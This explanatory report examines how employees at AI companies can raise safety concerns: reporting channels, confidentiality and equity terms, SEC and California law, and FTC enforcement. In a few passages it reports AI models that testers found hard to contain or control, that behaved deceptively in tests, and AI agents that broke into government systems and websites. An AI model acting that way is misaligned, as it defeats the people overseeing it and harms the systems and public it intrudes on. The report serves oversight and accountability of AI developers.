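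The Institute's scores are only a rough guide, even to what the policies contain. It gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI describes this in its policy. It gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one. It also gave Google DeepMind 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, despite the company's earlier survey answer. A difference of a few tenths between the leading companies therefore means very little.

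All nine companies scored 0 for regularly measuring how well their systems for reporting concerns work, including how long investigations take, how many staff who report concerns suffer retaliation, and whether those staff are satisfied with the process. The scores may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since some companies could be collecting these figures privately. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses the channels or what happens to the people who do.

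Even published figures would be hard to interpret, because a low number of reports may mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to speak. The Institute praises Microsoft for transparency about its whistleblowing system, yet Jones's first report might appear in a yearly total only as a closed case. More useful figures would show how often reports led to product changes and how many of the employees who made them were still at the company a year later.

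Anthropic has gone furthest towards providing such evidence. It has committed to internal and external reviews of compliance with its reporting policy, a commitment that AIWI says no other frontier AI company had publicly made before. It has also given METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, some informal information about how staff use its reporting channel. If Anthropic published regular results, it would be the first AI company to reach Level 2. Publishing such results is fairly common in other industries. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

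### Why employees may stay away

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at AI companies and says that many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said they felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected to face "subtle, indirect consequences" for reporting a concern rather than be fired. AIWI's campaign page does not give the number of people interviewed or surveyed, so these answers show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

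Some of the distrust comes from the involvement of company lawyers. A company lawyer has to protect the company's interests and has no general duty to pass a complaint to the government. The same legal department may later defend the company if the employee sues for retaliation. It might also withhold records the employee needs by claiming attorney-client privilege, which can keep conversations between a company and its lawyers out of court. OpenAI moved the central role from Legal to Compliance, and it told the Institute that investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But AIWI notes that OpenAI has not ruled out using privilege to withhold such records, and the Institute gave the company 3 out of 10 on whether it has an impartial person or department to receive reports.

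The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, however, so a high percentage is to be expected. About three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had already tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. The research does not show how likely a person who reports a concern is to suffer retaliation. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern.

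Anonymous reporting is also less useful in a small team. If only three people tested a chatbot for dangerous advice, a manager who reads an anonymous report of the results will suspect those three. The Integrity Line can hide which computer sent the report, but it can't hide that very few people knew the failure rate. Removing the details would protect the tester but leave Compliance with little to check.

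OpenAI says Compliance can consult its AI experts under safeguards that hide case details where necessary. An expert may then know too little to judge the concern. Anthropic says it has AI experts within the whistleblowing function, which is probably better because fewer of the reporter's colleagues have to see the evidence. Neither approach can do much to protect the reporter if the fix reveals which test prompted it.

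### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In autumn 2026, serious internal disagreements at AI companies reached the press. A researcher named Marks resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that companies had no reliable way to align their systems. According to Fortune (2026), he said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Two months later, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems,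 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff feared that the companies would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson said Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

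The sources are anonymous, and some of the people Mills spoke to are outside the companies, so the article cannot show what share of employees hold these views. But the companies did not deny that these debates were happening, and both acknowledged that safety might require them to slow down.

The reporting channels are poorly suited to these doubts. At OpenAI, the leaders who would approve a release presumably know that many researchers object to it, so Compliance could find that the right people had enough information and close the case. At Anthropic, the published policy would help an employee who thought a release broke the RSP, but not one who thought the RSP itself was too weak. Anthropic told the Institute that it also accepts credible safety concerns when no specific policy has been broken, but it has not published its rules for handling them, so outsiders cannot tell whether such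 a concern would reach the board.

Mills does not report whether any of the sources tried an official channel before speaking to a journalist. If they disclosed confidential information, OpenAI could treat its employees' conversations with Axios as misconduct, even though it had promised in writing not to retaliate if they took the same concerns to Congress.

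## Contracts and equity terms that discourage reports

OpenAI's policy allows staff to take a concern to Congress but treats a leak to the press as misconduct. AI companies back such rules by asking people to sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and some offer a second agreement when people leave. Former employees no longer have a job to lose, but they may still keep quiet because of what they signed.

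### What each term does to a person deciding whether to speak

Suppose the homework chatbot tester resigns. She owns shares in the company, and it offers her severance pay if she signs a separation agreement.

She signed a confidentiality agreement on her first day. Such agreements usually cover any nonpublic information, including the one-in-twelve failure rate. She can say publicly that homework chatbots worry her, but the company can sue if she reveals the number that would make people believe her.

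A *non-disparagement clause* bars a current or former employee from criticising the company. It can cover opinions and facts that are already public, so an employee might breach it by reposting a critical news story. If the agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an employee is silent because she is satisfied or because she signed it.

Equity can deter even someone who would risk a lawsuit. Some contracts let a company cancel shares an employee has already earned. A private company can also keep former staff from selling their shares, because there is no open market and they often depend on sales the company organises. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "just sort of stressing" about his locked-up equity, a huge part of his net worth, though he did not say that anyone had threatened it. According to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein,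 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June 2026. A stock market listing would weaken the pressure from blocked sales, since former staff could eventually sell without the company's help.

A waiver of government awards lets a tester report to the SEC but makes her give up any payment for doing so. A notice clause requires her to tell the company before she contacts an agency, which ends her anonymity and gives managers time to talk her out of it. Some contracts require the company's consent before she can contact an agency.

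If a company punishes an employee for reporting a concern, a compulsory arbitration clause requires her to take her claim to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The hearing is usually closed, so colleagues who have seen the same fault may never learn that she complained. The clause does not bind the government, though. The US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a federal agency could bring its own case on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate.

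Courts would refuse to enforce some of these terms. But few employees know which ones, and legal advice costs money, so even an invalid clause can keep them from reporting.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left, which put about $2 million in equity at stake, according to TIME. Kokotajlo estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

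The clause was part of a long "general release". Departing staff who did not sign within sixty days stood to lose their vested units, the equity they had already earned. The release also required arbitration, barred them from recruiting OpenAI's staff and was confidential. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024 and found two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the events where they could sell their units.

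Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that he had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad power to cancel equity or block its sale. His signature does not prove that he had read those passages, but the papers show that the power was not limited to the exit forms.

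On 23 May, in a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo should not have lost his equity in the end. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson said, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now."

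Kelsey Piper, who reported the story for Vox, later wrote that OpenAI had widely kept this promise. Some people who signed before 2019 did not get the memo, but those she knew of could get a release by emailing HR. The exceptions were mutual agreements. These included the one with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and, Piper thought, probably those with Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI.

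Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them from its standard terms. He did not rule out that some had been secret, but said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo. Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four who were still there signed anonymously. They and the other signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

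1. A company should not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

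OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signers limited it by agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.

Saunders, one of the signers, explained the reasoning in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or details of safety measures that give no competitive advantage. The homework chatbot's failure rate would fall into the second group. A company might reasonably worry about who decides that a process has failed, since an employee who loses an argument about a launch could think that it has. OpenAI's 2026 rule on media leaks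 falls short of the fourth principle.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint with copies of the agreements. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to review all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it tell staff about their rights.

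OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not directly answer the allegations about consent and awards.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication violates the rule. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page, the rule applies to more than employers, but only the SEC can enforce it. The tester could therefore report an unlawful clause but could not sue under the rule.

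The SEC can act against a clause without proving that it silenced anyone. In its first case, in 2015, the engineering contractor KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had stopped. In 2023 it settled with the game company Activision Blizzard, which had required former staff to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information. Later that year it acted against the energy company Monolith over waivers of awards for reporting. The SEC reasoned that the waivers removed "critically important financial incentives" to report, according to the National Law Review (2023). Monolith was privately held, so OpenAI could not have avoided the rule in 2024 by arguing that it had no public shareholders.

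As of December 2026, there is no publicly known SEC enforcement action over OpenAI's agreements. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint without announcing anything. In a letter to Altman on 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023 and the number of employees who had asked permission to share information with federal authorities.

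The SEC still enforces the rule, though the penalties can be small. On 22 May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 for making departing staff waive any award, even though they could still take part in investigations. About 148 people signed, according to the SEC's order *In re Foot Locker* (2026). The fine was about $1,000 per agreement, well below many earlier penalties for similar violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). At that rate, a company with 1,000 unlawful agreements would pay about $1 million, half of what Kokotajlo alone risked.

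The rule covers a report that an AI developer misled investors, for example by claiming safeguards it had switched off. It would cover the homework company's promise to parents only if the company had told investors something similar. It does not cover a report about a dangerous model if the company has told investors nothing false about it, and it does not stop a company from restricting reports to the FTC. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, they will have to tell investors much more about their risks, which will give employees more statements to check against what they know.

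### Trade secrets and California law

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). It also protects disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts or lose the right to some damages from the employee. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the immunity provision among the laws that OpenAI's terms may have breached.

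The tester could use this immunity to send confidential test logs to the state attorney general as evidence of a false promise to parents. The immunity would not cover a warning that a model is dangerous but lawful, or any disclosure to a journalist. It also would not stop the company from firing her, or excuse her if she broke into restricted files. Because the statute refers to liability under trade secret law, the company might still try to sue her for breach of contract.

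California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, limits silencing clauses in several statutes. They don't fit together neatly.

| California law | What it restricts | AI safety report it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code § 1102.5 | Company rules against reporting suspected violations to the government or internally | A false safety claim to consumers | Lawful dangers and reports to the press |
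| Government Code § 12964.5 | Exit terms that hide unlawful acts in the workplace | Suspected illegal conduct, possibly even if the employee makes it public | Lawful dangers and unrelated trade secrets |
| Civil Code § 1670.11 | Contracts that waive the right to testify about alleged crimes or sexual harassment | Testimony about a suspected crime, under a subpoena or at an agency's or legislature's written request | Most forecasts of danger |
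| SB 53 | Rules and contracts that stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even without a violation | Most product harm, and staff whose jobs do not involve safety risk |

The California legislature wrote the second of these laws mainly to address harassment and discrimination, so it is uncertain how far a court would apply it in a case about a faulty chatbot. The law also requires a company to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines may just have met that minimum, but a week is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk a large sum.

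None of these California laws clearly covers a tester who wants to tell a newspaper about a dangerous but lawful product. A proposed federal law for AI employees would void waivers of the rights it creates, including agreements to arbitrate, but it too mainly covers reports made to the government or within the company.

### Why companies want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Attackers can use a description of an unrepaired security flaw to exploit it. Rivals could also gain a lot from learning a company's training methods. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer, alleging that the engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television to capture executives' conversations about the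 company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

Leaks can also make safety debates inside a company less candid. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both companies, said people at Anthropic freely debated the risks he feared. He said OpenAI was more guarded, partly because leaks made it difficult to speak openly.

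These arguments are strong against publishing everything, since nobody can reliably take back a secret once it is online, but much weaker against a confidential report to an agency. Federal officials can face criminal charges if they reveal trade secrets without authority, and the SEC must generally protect a whistleblower's identity. An agency can also ask the company for its side before it acts. The tester would need to give the agency only her test results and emails about the launch, and nobody could rebuild the chatbot from those.

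In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several federal agencies, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). An employee reporting a serious flaw to an agency might therefore describe the danger first, then agree on a secure way to send the technical details.

Giving information to a private safety group is legally riskier than reporting it to an agency, even if the group keeps it secret. OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why sharing it was a firing offence. OpenAI denies firing them for their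 safety concerns, and the researchers deny giving outsiders its confidential information.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reserved judgment on the firings but said California generally protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The "Right to Warn" signers would disagree, at least where a company has no adequate internal process for raising concerns. Safety groups often understand AI models better than a regulator does, but they don't have an agency's legal duties to keep secrets.

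### Jacob Coxon's public statement

Coxon spent about three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months and gave up equity that would have vested after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI. If those shares have vested, OpenAI's 2024 promise never to take back vested equity should protect them, even though he has publicly criticised the company. Neither he nor the companies have said publicly which contract terms still bind him.

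Coxon probably avoided much of the legal danger because he mostly gave opinions. He told TIME that he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. He could argue this from public events such as the Hugging Face breach. A confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce against such an opinion, although a non-disparagement clause could still forbid him from voicing it. The First Amendment would not be a reliable defence, because it mainly limits the government and does not generally stop a private company from enforcing a contract.

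Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. So at least one current employee felt able to endorse the warning publicly.

On 5 October, Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Courts are reluctant to let a private contract block testimony that the law compels, which helps witnesses under subpoena but not Coxon. New York's general whistleblower law covers testimony to elected local bodies, including testimony about a substantial and specific danger to the public, but it is unclear whether it would protect someone who had already left a California company.

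Some of the testimony concerned companies' internal practices. Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said Google signed a Pentagon contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing safeguards he had proposed. Such claims are more useful to a regulator than a prediction of disaster, but they are also more likely to lead to a dispute about confidentiality. Turner first told his story in a July essay, before the hearing, and a later subpoena would not protect that publication.

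ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council they were focused on safety. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. Speaking confidentially would make it harder for a company to identify them, but the council cannot release them from their contracts.

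Whistleblowers who go to the press before the SEC can also miss out on an award. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery. He did not give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

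## What a consumer protection agency can do with an insider's report

Shane Jones took his report on Copilot Designer to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC can act on an employee's warning only if the warning helps show that a company misled consumers or injured them unfairly. It has no general power to declare a chatbot or image generator unsafe and take it off the market. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek fines sooner.

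### From a report to a demand for documents

Suppose a company markets its image generator as safe for everyone, but an engineer there finds that it adds sexual or violent content to pictures made from harmless prompts. She can file a complaint on the FTC's website, or write to a commissioner or to the Bureau of Consumer Protection, whose lawyers bring these cases. Website complaints go into a database that receives millions a year, many about scams, and the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. A letter to the bureau with a few documents attached is probably more likely to reach someone who can judge it.

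The bureau's lawyers do not have to investigate. If they are interested, they can try the product, save copies of the advertising and interview the engineer. They can also send the company an access letter, which asks for information without compelling an answer.

The FTC can compel a company to provide information with a *civil investigative demand* (CID), which a commissioner can issue only under a resolution of the Commission. A CID can require documents, testimony and written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). Press reports often call these demands subpoenas, but the FTC may not use ordinary subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel a CID. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

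An insider is especially useful when the agency's lawyers draft a civil investigative demand (CID), because they can't ask for a test by name if they have never heard of it. The insider can tell them what the test was called, when the company ran it and who received the results. Agency staff are more likely to believe documents from the ordinary course of business than a company's oral assurances, according to a 2017 article by practitioners in Antitrust magazine. A bug report that the insider filed months before any dispute is such a document, and so is her manager's reply.

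A specific request could also identify her if only a few people saw the test. The lawyers can reduce that risk by asking for a broad category of documents that includes the test, such as all safety evaluations over two years.

The FTC generally keeps investigations secret. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), staff may tell potential witnesses and other third parties about an investigation only to the extent needed to advance it. So the engineer might get one long phone call and then hear nothing for two years, even if the investigation is going well.

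The FTC can confirm an otherwise confidential investigation if the company has already disclosed it in a press release or public filing, or if the Commission decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. A company that petitions to cancel a civil investigative demand also gives up some secrecy, because these petitions normally go on the public record. *The Federal Trade Commission's Enforcement Authority and Consumer Protection Priorities* (Cole, Kraver and Nash, 2025) reprints an order rejecting such a petition from a group of car dealers. If staff drop a case, they may send the company a closing letter, and the FTC publishes some of these letters. The FTC has no general duty to explain the decision to the person who reported the problem.

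The FTC can also share confidential material with other enforcement agencies that promise to protect it. The engineer's report could therefore help a state attorney general even if the FTC never brings a case.

### What the FTC has to prove

A practice is *deceptive* if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning important enough to affect a consumer's choice. A practice is *unfair* if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can succeed by proving either.

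The table applies these tests to the engineer's report. The documents are examples of what a company might hold.

| What the FTC must show | The image generator | Internal documents that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: a representation or omission | The company rates its app "E for Everyone" and does not mention harmful images | Drafts of the advertising, and the answers the company gave to obtain the rating |
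| Deception: likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Parents take the rating to mean that ordinary prompts give harmless pictures | Test results for ordinary prompts, and complaints from surprised parents |
| Deception: material | Parents would not let a child use the app if they knew | Market research, or an email predicting that a warning would drive families away |
| Unfairness: substantial injury | Users make fake nude images of classmates, or the product gives children dangerous instructions | Records of serious complaints and requests to remove images |
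| Unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | Nobody typing "car accident" expects a sexualised woman, and a classmate in a fake image may never have used the product | Logs that match harmless prompts to harmful images |
| Unfairness: not outweighed by benefits | A better filter would stop most of the harm and block few legitimate pictures | Tests of that filter, its estimated cost and the decision not to use it |

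The exact wording of the company's claim matters. Microsoft's slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." could mean only that Copilot was widely available. An age rating is a more specific statement about who should use the product, so it would probably be better evidence of deception.

The failure rate also matters. Reasonable parents know that software makes mistakes, so one bad picture in ten million might not make the rating misleading, but one in fifty probably would. A tester should therefore record every prompt she tries, including those that produce harmless pictures.

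The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew its claim was false, because a sincere mistake can still mislead consumers. But evidence that staff knew it was false strengthens the case. It undermines the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the problem, and it may show that the company had no reasonable basis for its claim. It can also affect whether consumers get any money.

Unfairness is often harder to prove. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair by itself. A child's distress at a violent picture might therefore not be enough, but self-harm after a chatbot gave instructions for it would clearly be a substantial injury. The unfairness test can, however, apply to a company that promised nothing about safety.

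### Settlements, orders and the missing first fine

After an investigation, the FTC can bring a case if it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. It can file a complaint before its own administrative law judge or, in some cases, sue directly in federal court.

Many companies settle. In an administrative settlement, the company accepts an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. The engineer can finally read the FTC's allegations and comment on whether the order would fix the problem. She may still not see the evidence, since a settlement avoids the trial where her test results might have become public.

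If the company contests the case, the judge hears evidence and makes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. A final order might forbid false safety claims, require particular tests or make the company report on its compliance. Administrative orders usually last 20 years.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first breach of Section 5. If a company breaks a final FTC order, however, a federal court can impose civil penalties, which in 2025 were capped at $53,088 per violation. Facebook paid no fine under its 2012 privacy settlement with the FTC, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of the resulting order. An employee whose company is already under an FTC order should therefore mention it in the report, because a breach may expose the company to penalties immediately.

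Refunds are also difficult for the FTC to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to recover money for consumers. The FTC can still seek compensation after it wins an administrative case, but it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The engineer's emails could help show this, particularly if an executive read them and kept the old advertising. But if the image generator was free, its users may have little money to recover.

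Congress and the FTC have created exceptions for some conduct:

- **Breaches of specific rules.** A company can face penalties for a first violation of certain FTC rules, including the one on children's online privacy.
- **Practices the FTC has already condemned.** The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had found the same practice unlawful in an earlier litigated case. It usually proves this by showing that it had sent the company a notice.
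- **Failure to remove intimate images.** Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek penalties from platforms that do not.

The last exception covers the platform that hosts an image, so it helps more with X's handling of complaints than with Grok's design. None of these exceptions clearly covers a general promise that an image generator is safe for everyone.

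### How Meta's leaked rules led to official inquiries

A single internal Meta document drew attention much faster than Jones's letters had. In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the rules Meta gave the people who built and trained its chatbots. Under these rules, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. It could also make up medical information, or write an argument for a user that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

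Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. According to PC Gamer, a Meta representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company prohibited content that sexualised children. Meta did not comment on the passage about race.

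Reuters published the story on 14 August, and official reactions followed quickly:

- **15 August.** Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry. In his letter to Meta's chief executive, Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave the company until 19 September to produce every version of the rules.
- **25 August.** Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies. They cited the leaked rules and warned that they would hold companies responsible for harm to children.
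- **11 September.** The FTC announced orders to seven companies that offered chatbots, including Meta.
- **18 September.** After a hearing at which parents described their children's suicides, Hawley also demanded chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

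Hawley's first letter shows how one leaked document can lead investigators to others. Without the leak, an outsider could hardly have made such precise requests. He asked for a list of the products the rules governed, the guidance for enforcing them, and their "known gaps/exceptions". He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had applied.

The leak added to existing concern and made it harder for officials to wait, but it probably did not cause the FTC's orders by itself. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had already called for a study of companion chatbots and children's mental health.

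Jones had shown what Copilot Designer could produce, and Microsoft could reply that it was improving its filters. The Meta document recorded what Meta had decided to permit, so nobody needed a failure rate to understand it, and the company could not dismiss it as a rare malfunction. A tester who finds a written decision to accept a risk should therefore tell the agency about it, even if her own results seem more alarming.

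Reuters has not publicly identified its source, so it is unclear whether an employee supplied the rules. The reporter's questions gave Meta a chance to change the document before any official had asked for it. A confidential report to an agency could have let investigators demand the original first, but it might also have sat unread while the rules stayed in force.

### The companion chatbot orders

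In September 2025, the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. A *companion chatbot* imitates a friend, partner or other character and encourages the user to build a relationship with it. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reports that the FTC asked how the companies evaluated the safety of these products and limited their use by children and teenagers. It also asked about advertising and the handling of personal data.

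The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require written reports from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land. They could ask the Commission to limit the orders, but those that ignored a formal notice of default could face daily penalties.

A 6(b) study can show how a whole industry behaves, and the FTC can publish parts of what it learns. But a study does not itself produce an order against any company, and it can take years. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published findings from the companion chatbot study.

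These orders give employees another reason to keep accurate records. If a company told the FTC that it tested its chatbot on conversations about self-harm before every release, an employee might know that it had skipped the test twice. But the FTC does not usually publish companies' answers, so most employees would not know what their employer had claimed.

### Where the agency is heading

The FTC's completed AI cases mostly concern companies that exaggerated what a product could do. Besides bringing the "robot lawyer" case, it ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about the accuracy of its AI-detection tool. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. It had alleged that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service that used "active listening". These cases show that the agency will act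 on false claims about AI, but none involved a chatbot or image generator that harmed its users.

In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of letting customers generate false product reviews. The Commission cancelled its order against the company in December 2025, after a change of leadership, because it decided that the complaint did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. An engineer who reports only that people *could* misuse her company's product may now get little response. She would do better to show that the company lied about its safeguards or that people have already suffered serious harm.

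On 1 July 2026, the agency proposed a policy on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Under the proposal, a developer would probably be deceiving consumers if it secretly steered a model's answers towards goals users did not expect. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that this could include steering answers to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's. A developer could avoid liability by disclosing the steering clearly and conspicuously.

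Keith Fentonmiller criticizes the proposal in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). He points out that the FTC did not identify any deceived consumers, and he argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model says, much as it protects an editor's. If the FTC adopts the policy, a report from an employee who knows about hidden steering could interest the agency. The policy could also make some companies nervous about safety filters, since these change a model's answers too. A clear notice would probably reduce that risk.

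The agency became more aggressive that autumn. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that the company was likely to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny.

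Incident records and marketing materials together fit a deception case, because the FTC can compare what each company knew with what it told customers. Consumer law fits less well for the incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. For those incidents, the FTC could look for false public statements about security, or for consumers harmed by a break-in.

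According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency confirmed the investigation to CBS News but declined to say more. There is no public sign that an insider's report prompted it, but current employees now know that FTC lawyers are looking for the sort of records they may have seen.

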